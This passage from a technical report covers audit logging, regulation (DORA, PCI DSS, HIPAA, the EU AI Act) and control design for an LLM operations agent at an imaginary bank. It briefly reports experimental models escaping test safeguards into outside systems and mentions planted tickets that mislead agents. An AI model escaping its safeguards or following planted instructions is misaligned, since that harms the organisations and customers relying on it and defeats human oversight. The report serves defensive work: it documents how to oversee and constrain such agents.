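If the model changes during the year, any control that depends on its behaviour needs separate evidence for the periods before and after the change. For example, if the supplier replaced the model in September, a spring test of how well the agent follows its instructions is poor evidence for the autumn. Evidence for the approval step remains good all year because that step is outside the model.

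### The record of one restart

Suppose the agent restarts prod-api at 3:53 a.m. with an engineer's approval. OpenAI's guide lists the minimum information to collect about such an action, from the person or system that started the work to its material effect. The table below adds the model version to that list and shows which system should supply each entry.

| Field | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|
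| Initiator | Memory alert 7719. No person. Agent's owner: head of payment operations | Monitoring system |
| Agent | prod-api agent, with the harness version | Agent's workload credential; harness |
| Model | Exact version, not just the product name | Model supplier's response |
| Task | Diagnose prod-api; may request a restart | Authorisation server |
| Inputs relied on | Memory reading of 94%, three log lines, January's incident note | Harness, checked against the log store |
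| Policy decision | Restart rule, version 3: alert open, no restart in the past hour, approval required | Authorisation server |
| Approval | Engineer's name, the time, and the exact command on the screen | Authorisation server |
| Action | Restart of prod-api at 3:53, with the token's identifier | Cloud platform |
| Effect | Memory at 42%; 31 payments interrupted | Monitoring system; payment records |

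An alert started this task, so the first row names the alert rather than a person. Naming the on-call engineer there would make it look as if the engineer had both requested and approved the restart. In act mode, the approval row would instead identify the standing approval, who granted it and when it expires.

The harness supplies as few log entries as possible because it is part of what the auditor is examining. But only the supplier's harness can show which text reached the model, so the bank needs a contractual right to those records and should request a sample before an incident occurs. Every system should attach the same incident number to its entries. Otherwise an investigator has to match them by time, which is unreliable if the systems' clocks disagree.

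The bank should also record blocked requests. If the agent tries to open the database and the cloud platform blocks it, the record shows that the control worked and may be the first sign that an attacker has planted a ticket. OpenAI wants responders to be able to distinguish blocked attempts from unauthorised actions that succeeded.

### Protecting and keeping the record

An audit trail is weak evidence if the agent or its administrators can edit it. The agent's account should be able to add log entries but not change or delete them, and the people who run the agent should not also run the log store.

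Many log systems add a hash to each entry, a short fingerprint that changes if the content changes. Each hash also depends on the one before it:

*hash of entry n = H(content of entry n, hash of entry n − 1)*

If someone later alters the entry for the restart, its hash no longer matches, and correcting that hash breaks the link to the next entry. An intruder who controls the whole store could recalculate all the later hashes, so the bank should regularly send the latest hash to a system that other people run. You cannot tell from the hashes whether an entry was false when the harness wrote it, but comparing the harness's entries with the cloud platform's will expose many such cases.

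Retention can also fail when agent telemetry outlasts the log lines it refers to. The bank in the earlier example keeps its original log lines for 90 days and its agent telemetry for a year. If the telemetry only points to the log lines, an auditor who looks after six months will find that the agent relied on three lines that no longer exist. Keeping every prompt for years would solve this but create another large store of customer data. A better compromise is to keep the pseudonymised lines the agent read for as long as the record that refers to them.

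### Reruns and explanations

An auditor can usually rerun an ordinary program on the same input and expect the same output. An agent may propose a different repair when rerun, because models usually choose each token partly at random. Turning off the randomness doesn't guarantee the same answer. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can slightly change the result, and that order can depend on how many other requests the supplier is processing. A tiny difference can change one token, which then affects the rest of the answer. The supplier may also have retired the model, and a live query will return current memory usage instead of the reading the agent originally saw.

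The bank should therefore save the model's inputs and outputs when each decision is made, so that an auditor can follow the decision without reproducing it. These records are enough to answer most audit questions, which concern what the agent was allowed to do and who approved it.

Establishing why the agent chose a restart is harder. The European Commission's *AI Act* page says that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system took a particular action. Agents often write out their reasoning before they act, but this text is weak evidence of why they acted, as is an explanation written afterwards, such as the PocketOS agent's "confession".

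The agent's stated reasoning can still help investigators. If it quotes a ticket, they can run the model many times on the saved input, with and without that ticket. Suppose the agent proposes opening the database in 17 of 20 runs with the ticket and in none of 20 without it. That would be strong evidence that the ticket influenced the proposal, at least for the model version tested. The record should label the agent's account "model's explanation" and use "cause" only for what investigators establish.

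### Binding rules and the evidence they call for

DORA is binding law for financial firms in the EU. In the United States, the Security Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) binds health organisations, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act binds listed companies. Contracts, rather than law, impose the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) on firms that handle card data. The NIST and OWASP material described earlier is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

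None of the four was written with LLM agents in mind. The table shows the evidence expected under each and where an agent makes that evidence harder to produce. ICT stands for information and communication technology.

| Rule | Duty | Evidence | Difficulty an agent adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA: changes | Record, test, assess, approve, implement and verify each change | A change record linked to the approval and the exact command | The agent chooses a change minutes before making it, which leaves little time for tests |
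| DORA: suppliers | Keep a register of all contracts for ICT services | Entries for the model, the harness and the cloud platform | One product can involve several suppliers |
| DORA: incidents | Classify incidents and report the major ones | Times of detection, classification and report | The agent's repair may be part of the cause |
| DORA: testing | Test systems behind critical functions at least once a year | Independent test reports and proof of repairs | The model may change between tests |
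| PCI DSS 4.0.1: access | Give system accounts the least privilege they need, and review them periodically | Permission lists and reviews that management has confirmed | The list does not show what the agent can do through other agents |
| PCI DSS 4.0.1: logging | Record who did what, when, from where, to which resource, and whether it worked | Twelve months of protected logs, three of them immediately available | Sub-agents may share one account |
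| HIPAA Security Rule | Analyse risks to electronic health data; record and examine activity in systems that use it | The risk analysis, activity logs and notes of reviews | One wide search can expose thousands of patients' details |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Maintain and assess controls over financial reporting | Samples of changes, access lists and approvals | A control that relies on a model may not work the same way twice |

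### How DORA applies to an agent's repairs

DORA has applied since January 2025, and much of its detail is in technical standards that are also binding. The law firm CMS (2024) lists three that matter here, covering incident classification, supplier contracts and risk management.

The European Union's *Article 17 ICT change management* (2024), part of the risk-management standard, covers all changes to software, hardware, systems and security parameters. Rolling back a release or opening a database clearly counts as a change. A restart leaves the software and settings as they were, so the bank could reasonably treat it as a routine operation. It should put that decision in writing, because an auditor who disagrees may count every unapproved restart as a breach.

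The same article requires the functions that approve changes to be independent of those that request and implement them. This may be stricter than requiring a second person. At the imaginary bank, payment operations owns the agent, which both requests and makes the change. If an on-call engineer from payment operations approves it, the approval arguably comes from the same function that requested it. It is safer to have a separate change-management team approve the change. If nobody on that team is awake at 3:47, the team could approve a narrow class of repairs in advance, although the bank should check that its supervisor accepts this.

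Firms may also make emergency changes and document, reassess and approve them afterwards. An agent that labels all its repairs emergencies would turn this exception into the normal procedure, so a person should decide which repairs qualify. The European Union's *Article 38 ICT project and change management* (2024) requires even small firms under DORA's simplified regime to record, test, assess, approve, implement and verify every change. Aquilina's *ICT Change Management under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)* (2026), a summary from Malta's financial regulator, emphasises clear governance, segregation of duties and thorough records.

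The bank must report major incidents within tight deadlines. An incident is generally major if it affects critical services and crosses two thresholds, such as more than 10% of the service's clients affected, more than two hours of downtime, or costs above €100,000. A successful malicious break-in that may lead to data loss needs no second threshold. The first notice is due within four hours of the bank classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after the bank becomes aware of it. An intermediate report is due 72 hours after the first notice, and a final report a month after the latest intermediate one.

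These rules do not address whether a bank becomes "aware" when its agent detects a fault or when an engineer reads about it. If the agent finds a failure at 3:47 and nobody looks until 8:30, the two interpretations differ by almost five hours. The cautious choice is to count from the agent's detection and have the agent wake someone when a threshold is close.

An agent can also hide a pattern of incidents that the firm must report. Smaller incidents count together as one major incident if they share an apparent root cause, occur at least twice within six months and jointly meet the criteria. The memory fault in prod-api had already occurred in January. If the agent restarts the application each time and closes the ticket as "resolved", each outage may stay below the thresholds even if the outages together exceed them. Most firms must check for recurring incidents monthly, and whoever does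 this should not rely only on the causes the agent recorded.

The supplier register must identify which contracts support critical or important functions. For those functions, the contract must give the bank and its supervisor rights of access, inspection and audit. Standard online terms may not include these rights, so the bank should check the terms before it connects an agent to payments.

Independent testers, who may be the bank's own staff, must test the systems behind critical functions at least once a year. Supervisors also select some firms for a test, usually every three years, in which specialists imitate real attackers on live systems. An agent that can restart a payment service should be in scope for both tests.

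### Card data, health records and company accounts

PCI DSS 4.0.1 treats people and programs differently, and its rule on interactive login may not cover agents. It restricts the use of system accounts for interactive login, which it defines as an individual logging in directly. An agent with a shell does much the same work as an engineer who has logged in, but it is not an individual, so a payment firm could argue that the restriction doesn't apply. Exempting the agent would defeat the purpose of the rule, which is to make every action traceable to someone, so the firm should log each of the agent's commands as it would an engineer's.

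If the agent reads card numbers in telemetry and sends them to the model, the model's supplier is handling card data and becomes part of the firm's PCI assessment. Filtering the numbers out beforehand is usually easier than assessing the supplier.

HIPAA's Security Rule requires a unique identifier for each user and defines a user as a person or entity with authorised access. That arguably includes an agent, which is another reason an agent should not share a nurse's or engineer's account. A model supplier that handles patient data for a hospital is a "business associate", so the hospital needs a contract with it that includes specific safeguards. The hospital must keep required documents, such as its risk analysis, for six years. The rule does not clearly apply that period to raw logs, so the hospital must choose and justify a retention period for them. The US health department proposed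 a stricter version of the rule in January 2025, so an assessor should check which version is in force.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires managers of US-listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting every year. At larger companies, an outside auditor also tests the controls. An agent is relevant to this work if it can affect systems that feed the accounts, such as a payment ledger. A weakness counts if it could reasonably lead to a wrong figure in the accounts, so an agent's permission to edit the ledger can be a finding even if the agent has never used it.

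US auditing standards let auditors rely on an earlier test of a fully automated control if they can establish that the program has not changed. This makes sense for a program that always refuses an unapproved payment, but not for an LLM that judges whether each payment looks approved, because an unchanged LLM can give different answers to the same input. Companies should keep the approval check in ordinary code and use the model only to prepare the request.

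### The EU AI Act in December 2026

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, moved those duties to later dates.

| Systems | Earlier date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses that the act lists, including critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under EU safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
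| High-risk systems already in use that are intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |

Other high-risk systems already in use on the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly. The regulation does not specify whether replacing the underlying model counts as such a change. Suppliers replace models often, so an organisation cannot rely on keeping this exemption.

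*Article 12* of the European Union's AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their life. Organisations that use such systems must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*, and financial firms keep them with the records that financial law already requires. *Article 12 and the Logging Mandate* (2026), by the security vendor FireTail, points out that the logging article does not specify how to protect records from tampering. DORA's risk-management standard requires protection against tampering and deletion, so a bank that met only the AI Act's logging rule would not meet DORA's standard.

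Technical standards are also late. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, since updated) shows that only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026. A supplier that advertises "AI Act compliant logging" therefore cannot be relying on a finished harmonised standard for logs.

Organisations that use any operations agent must already take measures to support the AI literacy of the staff who work with it. The July amendment clarifies that they need not guarantee a particular level of literacy. Training records for the engineers who approve restarts would be sensible evidence of these measures.

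### When an agent is a safety component

The most likely way for an operations agent to count as high-risk under the act is as a "safety component" in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure. The act takes its list of such infrastructure from an EU directive, which includes cloud services, data centres, internet exchange points and public communications networks but lists banking separately. A bank's payment application is therefore not critical digital infrastructure under the act, however many people depend on it, and the prod-api agent is very unlikely to be high-risk. Cloud providers and telecoms operators have more reason to check whether their agents are high-risk.

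The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), published in May, add the condition that the organisation using the system must also be a designated "critical entity" under the directive, as McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) explains. The Commission says in the guidelines that they are not binding and that authoritative interpretation is left to the EU's Court of Justice.

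The July amendment, which is binding, defines a safety component as one that is intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or whose failure may endanger them. The amendment excludes systems used only for non-safety aspects of automation, service efficiency and similar work, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

An agent that restarts customers' applications in a cloud data centre would normally not count as a safety component. The European Commission's page of examples, *Critical Infrastructure*, excludes trouble-ticket management and network optimisation but includes a controller for fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. If the cloud provider also let its agent adjust those alarms, the agent would probably become a safety component.

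An agent that can reconfigure a telephone network carrying emergency calls is harder to classify. Its purpose is to improve service, and the Commission's examples exclude systems with that purpose. But if a wrong change stopped people from reaching an ambulance, the agent's failure would endanger health, and the exclusion would not apply. The European Union's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* supports a narrower reading, in which safety components directly protect infrastructure or people. Recitals help to interpret a law but cannot override its articles, so the new wording probably carries more weight. The operator could avoid much of this uncertainty by technically preventing the agent from changing emergency routing.

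The agent's mode may also affect its legal classification. The Commission excludes a system that predicts power failures, partly because it warns an operator rather than acting. An agent that is excluded in read mode could therefore lose that exclusion in act mode, so a change of mode is a reason to review the classification.

### Supervisors and banks in late 2026

Supervisors began asking about agents before any had published rules specific to operations agents. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported in October that three US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were questioning banks about advanced AI. They asked, among other things, whether banks use Chinese-developed technology and whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank were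 pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. These accounts come from unnamed sources and describe supervisory pressure rather than new legal duties.

A bank can still prepare its answers. Its inventory should show who developed each model, including models it runs itself. Qwen3-14B, the small local model discussed earlier, was developed by the Chinese company Alibaba, so the bank would still have to include it in its answer if it ran the model in Frankfurt. A dated record of engineers stopping the agent and cancelling its tokens is better evidence of control over autonomous systems than a policy stating that they can.

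The Dubai Financial Services Authority (DFSA), which regulates firms in Dubai's international financial centre, examined delegated authority in *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026), a paper with a Cambridge-based research initiative. In it, the DFSA judges the deployed system by what it can access, what authority it holds and which critical operations it can affect. The regulator also asks whether a firm controls the intended outcome as well as the permitted action. For example, the agent had permission and approval for the prod-api restart, but 31 payments stopped midway. To show control of the outcome, the bank would need to record the expected effect before the restart and account for each of those payments afterwards.

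The paper describes itself as research for discussion. It is not guidance or DFSA policy, and it says its suggested safeguards do not signal future requirements. An auditor may use its questions but cannot report a firm for not following it.

Some banks have tightened their controls without waiting for rules. Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026) reported on 23 November that several large and mid-sized US banks were restricting their internal agents. They were reacting to incidents in which experimental OpenAI models escaped test safeguards and entered outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Reuters' unnamed sources, the banks were separating agents from critical systems, limiting their credentials and isolating test environments from daily operations. One source also described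 backup plans in case a bank has to shut an agent down, and limits on how long agents can keep working.

The report gives no figures for how well these measures work or how many banks use each one, so it cannot establish an industry standard. An auditor can still test the backup plan directly. In a planned exercise, the bank switches the agent off, introduces a memory fault into a copy of prod-api, and records how long its engineers take to find and repair it. If the engineers no longer know how, the bank depends on the agent, and its recovery plan has to account for that.

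## How the working conditions of operations change the design

Approvals take time, and the controls that enforce them run on systems that can fail. During an outage, an organisation may be short of time and working systems. A design that seems safe under normal conditions can then leave a hospital without patient records while an approval request goes unread.

### The cost of waiting for approval

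Google's reliability engineers count outages in "Bad Customer Minutes", according to Google Cloud. Each minute uses up part of a service's error budget, the amount of failure its team has agreed to tolerate. Waiting for approval adds to the count, so it is worthwhile only if:

*chance the repair is harmful × chance the approver notices × harm avoided > harm done while waiting*

Suppose a bank's prod-api is down and approving a restart takes 12 minutes. If one proposed restart in 50 would add two hours of downtime, and engineers would catch half of those, approval prevents an average of 1.2 minutes of downtime (0.02 × 0.5 × 120) but adds 12. Now suppose one proposed action in 50 would open the database to outsiders, and the bank would rather lose 10,000 minutes of service than expose its customers. If engineers again catch half, approval is worth 100 minutes of service (0.02 × 0.5 × 10,000).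 The figures are invented, but they show why the same wait can be wasteful for one action and worthwhile for another.

For restarts, the bank could pre-approve a runbook, a written procedure for a known fault, so that the agent can act at once. Existing runbooks are often unsuitable for this. *LLexus*, a paper on an agent that executes runbooks, describes them as long, uneven in quality and reliant on knowledge that engineers never wrote down. Engineers fill these gaps from experience, but an agent may guess. A runbook for an agent should therefore specify the exact command, its target, the conditions for running it and when to stop. Software outside the model should check those conditions.

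Emergency access, often called "break-glass" access, suits faults that no runbook covers. An engineer bypasses the normal approval, makes the repair and explains it to a reviewer afterwards. The reviewer can catch a bad decision but may be too late to reverse it. The bank should give this access to engineers, not the agent, because otherwise anyone who could fake an emergency could get the agent to bypass approval.

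Waiting for a person's approval is still right when a mistake would be permanent, but the bank can shorten the wait. The harness can page the approving engineer when the investigation starts, so that they are at a screen when the proposal arrives. Google's AI Alert also uses the time before an engineer responds. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe it as a read-only system that collects evidence within about two minutes of an alert.

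### When the outage disables the tools for fixing it

Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many other companies' websites, protects its infrastructure with its own security products. A failure of the whole network could therefore lock its engineers out of the tools they need to repair it. This is a circular dependency, in which recovering a system depends on the system itself.

After two global outages in late 2025, Cloudflare reviewed which tools its engineers need to inspect, debug and change production systems. It built backup ways to authorise access to 18 key services. The earlier emergency routes covered few tools, and only a handful of people could use them. On 7 April 2026, more than 200 staff practised using the new routes.

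An operations agent adds dependencies of its own. For the imaginary bank, the list might look like this:

| What fails | What the agent loses | What has to work without it |
|---|---|---|
| The model supplier, or the connection to it | Diagnosis and proposals | Ordinary alerts that page an engineer, and a runbook the engineer can open offline |
| The identity service | New tokens; the last restart token expires within five minutes | Emergency accounts for engineers that do not use that service |
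| The cloud region | Telemetry, and perhaps the agent's own container | A copy of recent telemetry elsewhere, and a way to move payments to another region |
| The chat platform | The incident channel | Approval by phone |

The bank can check the list by cutting each connection in turn on a test copy and recording what stops working. Wider emergency access also gives thieves more to steal, so every use should set off an alarm, and the bank should replace the credentials afterwards.

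### When a blocked action should change nothing

Cloudflare now plans how each critical product behaves when something it needs is missing or unreadable. Where it can, the software keeps using the last good configuration, which Cloudflare calls failing stale. Otherwise it either fails open, continuing with reduced protection or function, or fails closed, stopping. Cloudflare's November 2025 outage began with a faulty update to its bot detection system. Under the new rules, the software would keep using the old data or, if it had none, let traffic through. A bank would want a check on large transfers to fail closed, so that no transfer goes through unchecked.

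The permission check on an agent's changes should fail closed. If it rejects a repair or does not respond, the harness leaves the system as it is and pages a person. The check should cover every command in the repair before the first one runs. Otherwise the agent might stop prod-api, find that it is not allowed to start it again, and leave the service down.

*Assurance-Scoped Reliability for Agentic Networks* (Erman, Francini and Papadis, 2026) warns of a fallback mode that relaxes policy unnoticed while the service appears healthy. At the bank, for example, a credential broker could lose contact with the authorisation server and reuse an earlier approval. Restarts would still work, so nobody would have a reason to investigate. The broker should therefore raise an alarm whenever it enters a fallback mode.

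Doing nothing is sometimes more dangerous than acting. Suppose a hospital's patient-record database will stop accepting entries in 20 minutes because its disk is filling up, and the approval system is down. Even then, the hospital does not have to let the agent improvise, because ordinary software can add disk space whenever free space falls below a limit, whether or not the agent is working.

An automatic action makes sense when the harm from waiting is imminent and nearly certain, and staff can easily reverse the action. Switching to a standby copy that holds yesterday's prescriptions fails the second condition, because doctors may act on the old data before anyone switches back. That decision needs a clinician and an engineer with emergency access.

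### Freezes, isolated networks and old systems

Many organisations freeze non-essential changes at sensitive times, such as payday or the end of the financial year. If the freeze is stated only in the agent's prompt, the agent may still propose a rollback, so the authorisation server should enforce the dates. The server also needs a short list of repairs that remain allowed, since a freeze that blocked every restart could prolong an outage on the busiest day of the month.

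Google's risk check is more precise than a calendar because it considers the time of day, other deployments in progress, active incidents and how much error budget remains. For example, taking a group of machines out of service may be safe at night but dangerous at peak hours. The agent cannot take the machines out of service itself. It has to ask a separate control system, which confirms that enough capacity remains and applies the same limits to requests from people.

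On an isolated network, the agent cannot reach a hosted model, so it needs a local one. A small local model is best kept to read mode. Someone also has to carry in model updates and new runbooks, and the bank should treat each delivery as a change and test it.

Some old systems offer only one administrator account, which has power over everything. The bank can put a small service in front of that account, as it could for Kubernetes restarts, but the service then becomes a valuable target and can't add a test mode that the old system never had. If nobody can build the service safely, the agent should only read from that system.

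The bank should also limit how many machines one action can affect. A limit of five machines per command achieves little if the agent can send 20 commands, so the bank should count machines over a period, such as an hour. The infrastructure itself should enforce the limit. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a small pilot with agents that configure networks, found that a better-designed interface improved reliability but did not change how often the agents harmed other customers' networks. The routers kept those networks separate whatever the agent did. With only four runs per interface under faults, the pilot could easily have missed a difference, but Google's experience led it to the same conclusion, that no infrastructure tool should be able to take down production by itself, whoever uses it.

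### What the organisation can reverse

*Task-State Governance* (2026) divides agents' actions into three kinds. A reversible action can be undone with no lasting effect. A compensatable action has a lasting effect that a later action can offset, as when a refund follows a mistaken payment. An irreversible action has a lasting effect that nothing can offset. The paper concerns agents that operate graphical interfaces, but its categories also apply to infrastructure.

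Disclosure is usually irreversible. The bank can replace a leaked password, which makes the stolen copy useless, but it cannot change a customer's medical history once someone has read it. Devvret Rishi of Rubrik, which sells a rewind feature for agents, told IT Brew (2026) that bank transfers and actions outside a company's own systems are harder to undo. Rubrik has an incentive to play the problem down, so his statement is more credible than most vendors' remarks.

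Four techniques make changes safer, and each has a gap:

- **Dry run.** The system reports what a command would do without doing it. This catches a wrong name or a missing permission, but usually not a service that collapses under load after the change.
- **Snapshot.** The system saves its state so that engineers can restore it. Restoring a database to 3:50 a.m. also erases every payment recorded since then, and a snapshot stored on the volume it protects can vanish with it, as PocketOS found.
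- **Staged rollout.** The change reaches a few machines first and stops if errors rise. Cloudflare sends some updates to its free customers first. This limits damage that appears quickly, but not a slow memory leak.
- **Compensating action.** A second action offsets the first. Somebody has to write and test it beforehand, and some actions have none.

Many frameworks save an agent's progress at checkpoints so that it can resume after a crash. *ACRFence* (2026) describes how resuming this way can lead to a duplicate payment. An agent sends a transfer, crashes and resumes from a checkpoint saved before the transfer. It then writes the request again with a new reference number, so the bank accepts it as a new payment. To prevent this, the harness should assign the reference number to the task and store it outside the checkpoint, along with a list of completed actions.

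Restoring an agent from a checkpoint also restores any bad plan it had already made. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of them, but in 56 the agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again. These proportions may differ in operations, because most of the tasks were research questions rather than repairs and an LLM classified the failures. *AgentRewind* (2026) addresses this by restoring the agent and its environment together while keeping a memory of the failed attempt.

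### STRATUS, an agent with an undo function

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built an operations agent around the ability to reverse its own repairs. Separate agents detect faults, diagnose them, make repairs and undo them. Ordinary code decides which one runs next. The detection and diagnosis agents can only read. A repair works like a database transaction, which either takes full effect or leaves no trace:

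1. The system gives the repair agent a lock, so that no other agent in STRATUS can make changes.
2. It records the current state.
3. The repair agent runs up to 20 commands, with a dry run first where possible. The system rejects commands it cannot reverse or replaces them, for example by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.
4. The system compares the severity of the fault before and after. If severity has not increased, the repair stays.
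5. Otherwise the undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the most recent.

The severity score is a weighted sum:

*severity = w₁ × active alerts + w₂ × broken service commitments + w₃ × unhealthy machines*

Chen and colleagues prove that, after each completed repair or undo, severity is never higher than when the agent started. The proof assumes that undo restores the earlier state exactly. They concede that exact restoration is difficult for data inside applications and for effects on outside systems.

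On AIOpsLab, the benchmark that Yang and colleagues also used, STRATUS with GPT-4o solved 9 of 13 repair problems. The best of the other agents solved six. The researchers then removed parts of the design:

| Version | Problems solved, of 13 | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 9 | 13 min 32 s |
| Retries without undoing the failed repair | 3 | 20 min 22 s |
| One attempt only | 2 | 1 min 13 s |

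Undo made the retries useful, because a failed repair usually left the system harder to fix. The table also shows that the agent's first plan worked only twice. Newer models should do better than GPT-4o, but on a live service every failed attempt causes an interruption that customers notice. The proof covers severity only before and after a repair, so severity can still rise during the repair. In one of the paper's examples, it rises from 12 to 18 before falling to 9.

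On a second benchmark, ITBench, STRATUS solved 9 of 18 problems. In eight of them, the artificial fault disappeared when the agent restarted the affected component. Chen and colleagues say this might not work on real faults such as a wrong configuration, so the ITBench result is weak evidence of repair skill.

A more serious gap for a regulated organisation is that the severity score does not account for security. In Samaddar's staged outage, opening the database to the public network cleared the fault, so STRATUS would count the repair as a success and keep it. Leaked data would not raise the score either. A bank that adopts the method should add weakened security settings to the score or, better, forbid changes that weaken them.

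Yang and colleagues argue that STRATUS ties reasoning too closely to execution. *POLAR* (2026) points out that nobody can inspect STRATUS's undo sequence until after the repair has run, which matters to an approver who wants to know how the repair would be undone before agreeing to it. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review that covers rollback for agents, finds that the evidence for rollback and similar practices comes mainly from testbeds and code repositories rather than live systems.

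### An architecture for regulated security teams

STRATUS protects the health of a service but has no place for roles, data classes or named approvers. Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues (2026), in *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations*, start from those needs. Their design, published in May, is for security teams in financial firms. It has six main parts:

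- The Runtime Core handles storage, memory, policy enforcement and logs for all the agents.
- A Main Agent works with the analyst and passes tasks to specialists, initially for threat intelligence, compliance, incident response and reporting.
- The Model Gateway sends requests to a local or private model and records its version.
- The Context Broker controls which documents and memories reach the model.
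- The Tool Adapter Layer checks and logs every tool call.
- The Security Context is a record of the organisation, user, role, permitted data and tools, and expiry time for one piece of work.

The last part does most of the enforcement outside the model. The runtime creates a Security Context whenever an alert, schedule or person starts work, and nothing can widen it afterwards. The runtime checks the Security Context at eight points, including document searches, tool calls, memory and what appears on the analyst's screen. If the Security Context is missing, the runtime refuses the request and logs the refusal. A file describing the organisation goes into the prompt, but its text can never grant a permission.

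These checks keep an agent within its scope, but Fatouros and colleagues acknowledge that a planted ticket can still mislead it there. To address that risk, they rely on injection filters, confidence limits and human review in three tiers. The agent may do reversible enrichment and triage alone. An analyst must countersign reversible containment, and actions that are hard to reverse or affect customers need a named approver and a written reason.

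The weak point is that the Main Agent chooses the tier, partly from the severity and confidence of a finding, which planted text could influence. A bank that borrows this design should have ordinary code choose the tier from the command itself. It would also need an emergency route, because no tier covers an outage in which the named approver can't be reached.

Fatouros and colleagues wrote a test plan but had not carried it out. It calls for six tasks on one workstation with at least three models, one of them a stub that returns fixed answers. To pass, the runtime would have to refuse every out-of-scope request, but tier selection would need to score only 0.9 out of 1, so a system could pass while sending some dangerous actions to the wrong tier. For now the architecture is a useful list of places to put checks, but it provides no evidence that the checks work.

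### Hurried patches in November 2026

Repairs can also cause outages when there are too many of them. In mid-November 2026, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase all had outages, and an internal communications system at the US National Security Agency (NSA) failed. Forlini (2026) reports in *'A failure of implementation'*, published in Fortune, that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner linked the NSA and bank failures to badly implemented security patches. AI models had been finding software flaws so quickly that technical teams were racing to fix them before attackers could use them. Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to join 3,000 of its own staff in this work.

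The patching explanation is plausible but not settled. *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes the causes as unclear and patching as a likely major factor. *Patch Me If You Can* (Kuo, 2026) reports that the organisations affected by that month's wider run of outages gave ordinary reasons, such as a network upgrade, a router and a software release. These reasons could describe effects of the same rush to patch, or unrelated faults. None of the accounts shows that an operations agent installed the patches.

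How such patches fail is well understood, though. A security executive told Reuters that emergency patches reach core infrastructure within hours, often without full testing, and change components that everything else depends on. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes a congressional official who said that organisations were pushing through more patches at once than their systems were designed for. The founder of InstaLILY AI told Forlini that the person approving a patch sees a recommendation, "not the systems it touches." An engineer who approves an agent's repair from a short summary doesn't see the affected systems either.

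Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance disagrees that this is a failure. He compares it to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is disruptive but better than a collapse. He is right that delay is risky, but some vulnerabilities are more urgent than others. Of about 100,000 disclosed in 2026, attackers are known to have used 1,363, or 1.4%. The true number is probably higher, and attackers are getting faster, but the figures still support patching the exploited flaws first and testing the other patches properly.

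An operations agent should install changes no faster than the organisation can test them. If the bank can test 20 changes a day, installing more than 20 is unsafe, even if the agent can write 200. Automatic rollback after an outage can also undo a security fix. If a security patch makes prod-api fail and the agent restores the previous release, as its runbook allows, service resumes but the flaw returns. The rollback rule should therefore require a person's approval whenever the latest release contains a security fix.

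### A ladder from reading to autonomous repair

These conditions favour giving an agent authority in small steps, one kind of action at a time.

| Step | What the agent may do | Evidence needed first |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Query filtered telemetry | The bank knows where the data goes, and heavy searches do not slow the log store |
| Propose | Draft one kind of repair | Its diagnoses match what engineers established on past faults, and it reports no fault on healthy systems |
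| Act on one repair | Restart prod-api under fixed conditions | A long record of correct proposals; a tested way back; limits that held when testers tried to exceed them; engineers who can still do the repair themselves |
| Act on several repairs | Restart, roll back or add copies, with automatic undo | A staged rollout that halted a deliberately bad repair; a health score that includes security settings and unfinished payments; limits that hold across all agents |
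| Repair without a runbook | Plan and carry out its own sequence of changes | A controlled comparison with engineers on live systems that counts harmful side effects as well as repairs |

Papapanagiotou and colleagues consider the move from approved to unapproved action the critical one and ask for much stronger evidence for it. Even 300 correct proposals in a row are compatible with an error rate of about 1%, and a service with one memory fault a week would need almost six years to produce them. The bank will therefore have to supplement its live record with staged faults and replays of old incidents. The audit by Zhao and colleagues showed that there is no published comparison the bank can rely on for the top step.

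The agent should also lose permissions automatically, without a meeting. If its model is replaced, an undo fails, or prod-api changes in a way nobody has tested with the agent, it should go back to proposing repairs rather than making them. The bank should then ask for fresh evidence before it restores the permission, even if the night shift wants it back sooner.

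## Testing the agent before and after approval

An organisation needs evidence to grant or restore a permission, and most of it has to come from tests. Some tests measure the agent's behaviour, and others check whether the controls around it work. Behaviour takes many trials to measure because a model can behave well 299 times and badly on the next run. By contrast, a cloud platform that blocks a command will normally keep blocking it until somebody changes the settings.

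### The test plan

The imaginary bank tests its prod-api agent in five steps.

| Step | What the bank does | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Review code and configuration | Scans the harness, connectors and settings, and compares them with the deployment record | No unexplained credential, tool or permission |
| 2. Inject faults in a replica | Fills the memory, breaks a release and starts two faults at once, with healthy periods in between | The service recovers and stays healthy, nothing else changes, and the agent leaves a healthy system alone |
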